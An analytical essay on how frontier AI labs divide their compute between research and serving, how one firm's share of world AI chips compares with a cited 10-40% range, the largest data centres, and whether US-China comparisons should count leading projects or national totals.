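Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. No newer figure exists for the share of compute that a leading American lab uses for final training runs, but OpenAI's share may have fallen that year. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to grow to about $9 billion, while its new flagship model took less compute to train than the previous one.

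Other labs may devote more than half of their compute to research. Most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports that at least 73% of one frontier lab's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to the lab's 2026 accounts. Some of that share may be internal use of finished models rather than research.

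A training run also takes up a larger share of a firm's compute while it lasts than it does averaged over a year. If OpenAI had done all its final training for 2024 in three months, the runs would have used about 28% of an average quarter's compute, compared with 7% of the year's. This helps explain why *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) can describe training the most capable models as taking months and a large fraction of a company's computing power.

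The table applies OpenAI's ratios to Google, for which no such split is public. Its last three rows are an illustration rather than an estimate.

| Part of Google's compute, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Owned | 4.98 million | Epoch AI |
| Running | 3.42 million | Epoch AI |
| Available to Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Epoch AI |
| Research and training | 790,000 | OpenAI's even split in 2025 |
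| Final runs, averaged over a year | 76,000 | OpenAI's 9.6% in 2024 |
| Final runs, if squeezed into three months | 300,000 | Four times the average |

On these assumptions, Google owned 29% of the American stock, but its final training runs would have used less than 2% of that stock even at their peak. Google could commit much more. DeepMind's entire allocation was 9% of the American stock, and Google could also take chips from its other businesses.

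How easily a lab can move chips between uses is uncertain. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", but Anthropic warns in the same filing that leased or dedicated infrastructure may prove poorly suited to its needs. Better data would have to come from the labs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how they distribute compute among uses and that governments set up confidential reporting, with perhaps only industry totals made public.

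### The claim that one company owns 10 to 40%

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a single AI company owns between 10 and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at any time. It uses this range to argue that leading developers can keep increasing their compute for some years by taking a large share of the chip supply.

The range comes from Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), which used one lab's share of chip production to convert production forecasts into the size of the largest possible training run. For example, it estimated that a run in 2030 might need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one lab could get at most 20% of production, the world would have to make about 100 million.

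The study cites only one purchase to support its range of 10 to 40%, Meta's in 2023, which was reportedly a quarter of the H100s shipped to major companies. Meta bought 150,000 of the 650,000 H100s that Nvidia had shipped to those companies by the end of that year, or 23%. The range is a judgement based on figures like this, not the result of a calculation or survey. Meta's share also covers only one chip model and only large buyers. Its 150,000 H100s were only 4% of the 3.76 million data-centre processors of all kinds that Nvidia reportedly shipped in 2023, although many of the others were far weaker than an H100.

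Epoch AI's later data allow a better test. The table compares shares of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 with shares of the 12 to 16 million running.

| Company | Share of world compute owned | Share of running compute used by its AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 10–13% |
| Microsoft | 17% | no estimate |
| Amazon | about 12% | no estimate |
| Meta | 12% | 6–8% |
| SpaceX | 3% | 4–5% |
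| OpenAI | about 0% | 11–15% |
| Anthropic | about 0% | 7–10% |

The four largest owners fall within the range, but no company is in its upper half. A 40% share would have been eight million H100-equivalents, well above the top of Google's interval. The range is too high for AI labs. OpenAI and DeepMind are near the bottom of it by central estimates, and the other labs are at or below 10%. Epoch AI estimates that all Chinese companies together have just over 5% of the world's compute, not counting smuggled chips, so no single Chinese company comes close to the range.

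Lower shares strengthen the safety report's argument in one respect. A lab with 40% of the world's compute could grow at most 2.5-fold by taking chips from others, while a lab with 12% could grow about eightfold.

Shares nearer the top of the range could appear within several years. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that the largest two or three developers will reach 15 to 20%. In an illustration that Epoch AI doesn't present as a forecast, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their combined share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. Growth that fast would become harder to finance as the two labs ran out of capacity to take over from other firms.

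### What one large site shows

In September 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2 was the largest AI data centre in operation, with an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power, the electrical capacity for computing hardware, excluding cooling. By 6 November, Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken it with 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The order is uncertain because the two figures differ by 10%, and Epoch AI expects about a fifth of its power estimates to be wrong by a factor of more than 1.4.

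Colossus 2 probably still has more computing capacity than New Carlisle. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI estimates is about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. This implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. New Carlisle would have about 780,000 if all its chips were Trainium2s, and more if some were newer Trainium chips.

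| Site, November 2026 | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | about 1.2 million | about 1,200 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | about 780,000, if all Trainium2 | about 750 |
| Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | about 480 |

Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its computing capacity, because its Ascend 910B and 910C chips do less than half as much arithmetic per megawatt. Comparing Chinese and American sites by power alone would therefore greatly overstate China's computing capacity. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. It also finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, the largest site will have about five million H100-equivalents by early 2028, and Horinger's capacity will have fallen to about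 3% of that.

A site's size gives a minimum for its owner's total compute but little indication of how much the owner has elsewhere. In mid-2026, Colossus 2 held about 80% of SpaceX's compute. Google owns the most compute of any firm but spreads its chips over many campuses, so it has none of the three largest operating sites or the five largest planned ones. Ranking firms by their largest site would put SpaceX far above Google.

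Horinger is useful mainly because little else is known about what Huawei owns. Epoch AI lists Huawei as the owner of the site's chips, which amount to 81,000 H100-equivalents. That would have been over 4% of China's stock of AI compute at the end of 2025, though some of the chips may have arrived since. It is equivalent to about 12% of the Ascend compute that Huawei made in 2024 and 2025.

A training run can use less or more compute than a single site has. Several customers can share one campus, as SpaceX's own lab, Anthropic and others do at Colossus 2. A developer can also train one model across several campuses, as Google reportedly did with Gemini Ultra. Each site processes part of a batch of training data, and the sites then exchange the resulting changes to the model before starting the next batch.

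The exchange takes time, but good connections keep the delay manageable. Epoch AI's 2024 study considered a model with 16 trillion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, and a link carrying 51.2 trillion bits per second:

2 × 16 trillion × 8 bits ÷ 51.2 trillion bits per second = about 5 seconds per exchange

Sending signals around an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre adds only about 0.1 seconds. Running several such links in parallel would shorten the five seconds, at a cost that is modest beside the price of the chips, according to the study. Developers may soon need this method. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* projected that the largest training run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years, about twice what Colossus 2 has now.

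### Leading project or national total?

When several firms divide a country's compute, analysts disagree about whether to focus on the leading project's compute or the national total. The leading project's compute may matter most if AI development is a race to build the most capable system, but the national total matters more if firms or governments can combine scattered chips.

The choice can change the apparent American lead by a factor of three or more. The table compares the two countries' total stocks of compute, then compares OpenAI with ByteDance, which is probably China's largest user of compute. Except in the last row, the table assumes that ByteDance owns a fifth of the chips in China and uses a quarter of the compute that Chinese firms have abroad.

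| Comparison, end of 2025 | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute owned by American firms and all chips in China | 17 million | 1.82 million | 9 to 1 |
| The same, with Chinese firms' compute abroad | 17 million | 2.8 million | 6 to 1 |
| OpenAI and ByteDance | 1.74 million | 610,000 | 3 to 1 |
| OpenAI and ByteDance, if half of ByteDance's compute serves other products | 1.74 million | 310,000 | 6 to 1 |
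| OpenAI and ByteDance's traced chips in China | 1.74 million | 60,000 | 29 to 1 |

American compute is split among several strong rivals, so the gap between the two countries' leading projects could be much smaller than the national totals suggest. It could also be larger if ByteDance has little more compute than outsiders have traced to it. A developer behind the frontier can spend less on experiments by copying methods that others have tested, so the leader's advantage can be smaller in final training runs than in research budgets. OpenAI's research and development compute cost 35 times as much as MiniMax's, but its final runs cost only 15 times as much. Z.ai's figures do not show this pattern.

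The main argument for counting only the leading project is that rivals do not normally pool their chips. They also keep their unreleased models and experimental results to themselves, so they repeat many of one another's experiments.

The best evidence against this is that rivals already rent compute to each other. Renting Colossus 1 alone gave Anthropic about a quarter as much compute as it was using at the end of 2025. Anthropic's original agreement with SpaceX costs more than twice as much per year as its 2025 cloud bill, but Anthropic could afford it and did not have to wait for new chips or merge with its competitor.

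A country's total compute also limits how long a leading project can keep growing faster than the industry. OpenAI can quadruple its compute in a year while the world's total triples only because other users still have most of the chips. Epoch AI argues that once the largest labs use nearly all the chips, continuing at that pace would require annual investment in AI chips and data centres to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Leading labs in a country with more compute have more room to grow before they reach that point.

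The effect of new chips on any one lab depends on who receives them, but some analysts infer the strength of individual labs directly from national totals. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 could let it build some of the world's largest data centres and help its labs close the gap. That many chips would have exceeded China's entire stock at the end of 2025. But a firm that got a fifth of them would gain 600,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of what OpenAI was using.

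Governments could combine compute more deliberately. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint public-private project, which would start with a pilot and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Belfield argues that this could be safer and more legitimate than projects run by single companies or states, but that building such institutions may take years or decades. A merger that slow would come too late if the race is decided in the next two or three years.

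An emergency requisition could be faster, at least for large sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for monitoring AI chips under a treaty, estimates that authorities could locate large data centres within days or weeks. According to the proposal, they could easily find sites with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000, but it is uncertain whether they could find sites with 1,000. Moving chips to central sites would take longer because those sites might need new buildings. A government that wanted one large project could leave most chips where they are and connect the data centres.

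Pooling compute would help China less if the United States did the same. If the Chinese government could use every chip in the country for one project, that project would have about as much compute as OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. But about a quarter of those chips are smuggled, and many reached buyers in batches of a few hundred, so they would be hard to find and connect. If the American government combined the compute of only the five largest labs, the total of 6.1 million H100-equivalents would restore a US lead of more than three to one.

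The time available is therefore central to the dispute. Over a few months, the compute a lab already controls is probably the better guide to what it can train. Over several years, the national total matters more, because labs can rent or buy a larger part of it. Rental data would help show how quickly this happens if they recorded how long after signing a contract a lab can run a large training job on a rival's chips. Reports on how labs divide their compute would also help. If the best models came from labs with the largest training runs, the leading project should count for more. If progress depended more on how many experiments and AI agents a whole industry could run, even chips scattered across many firms would add to a country's strength.
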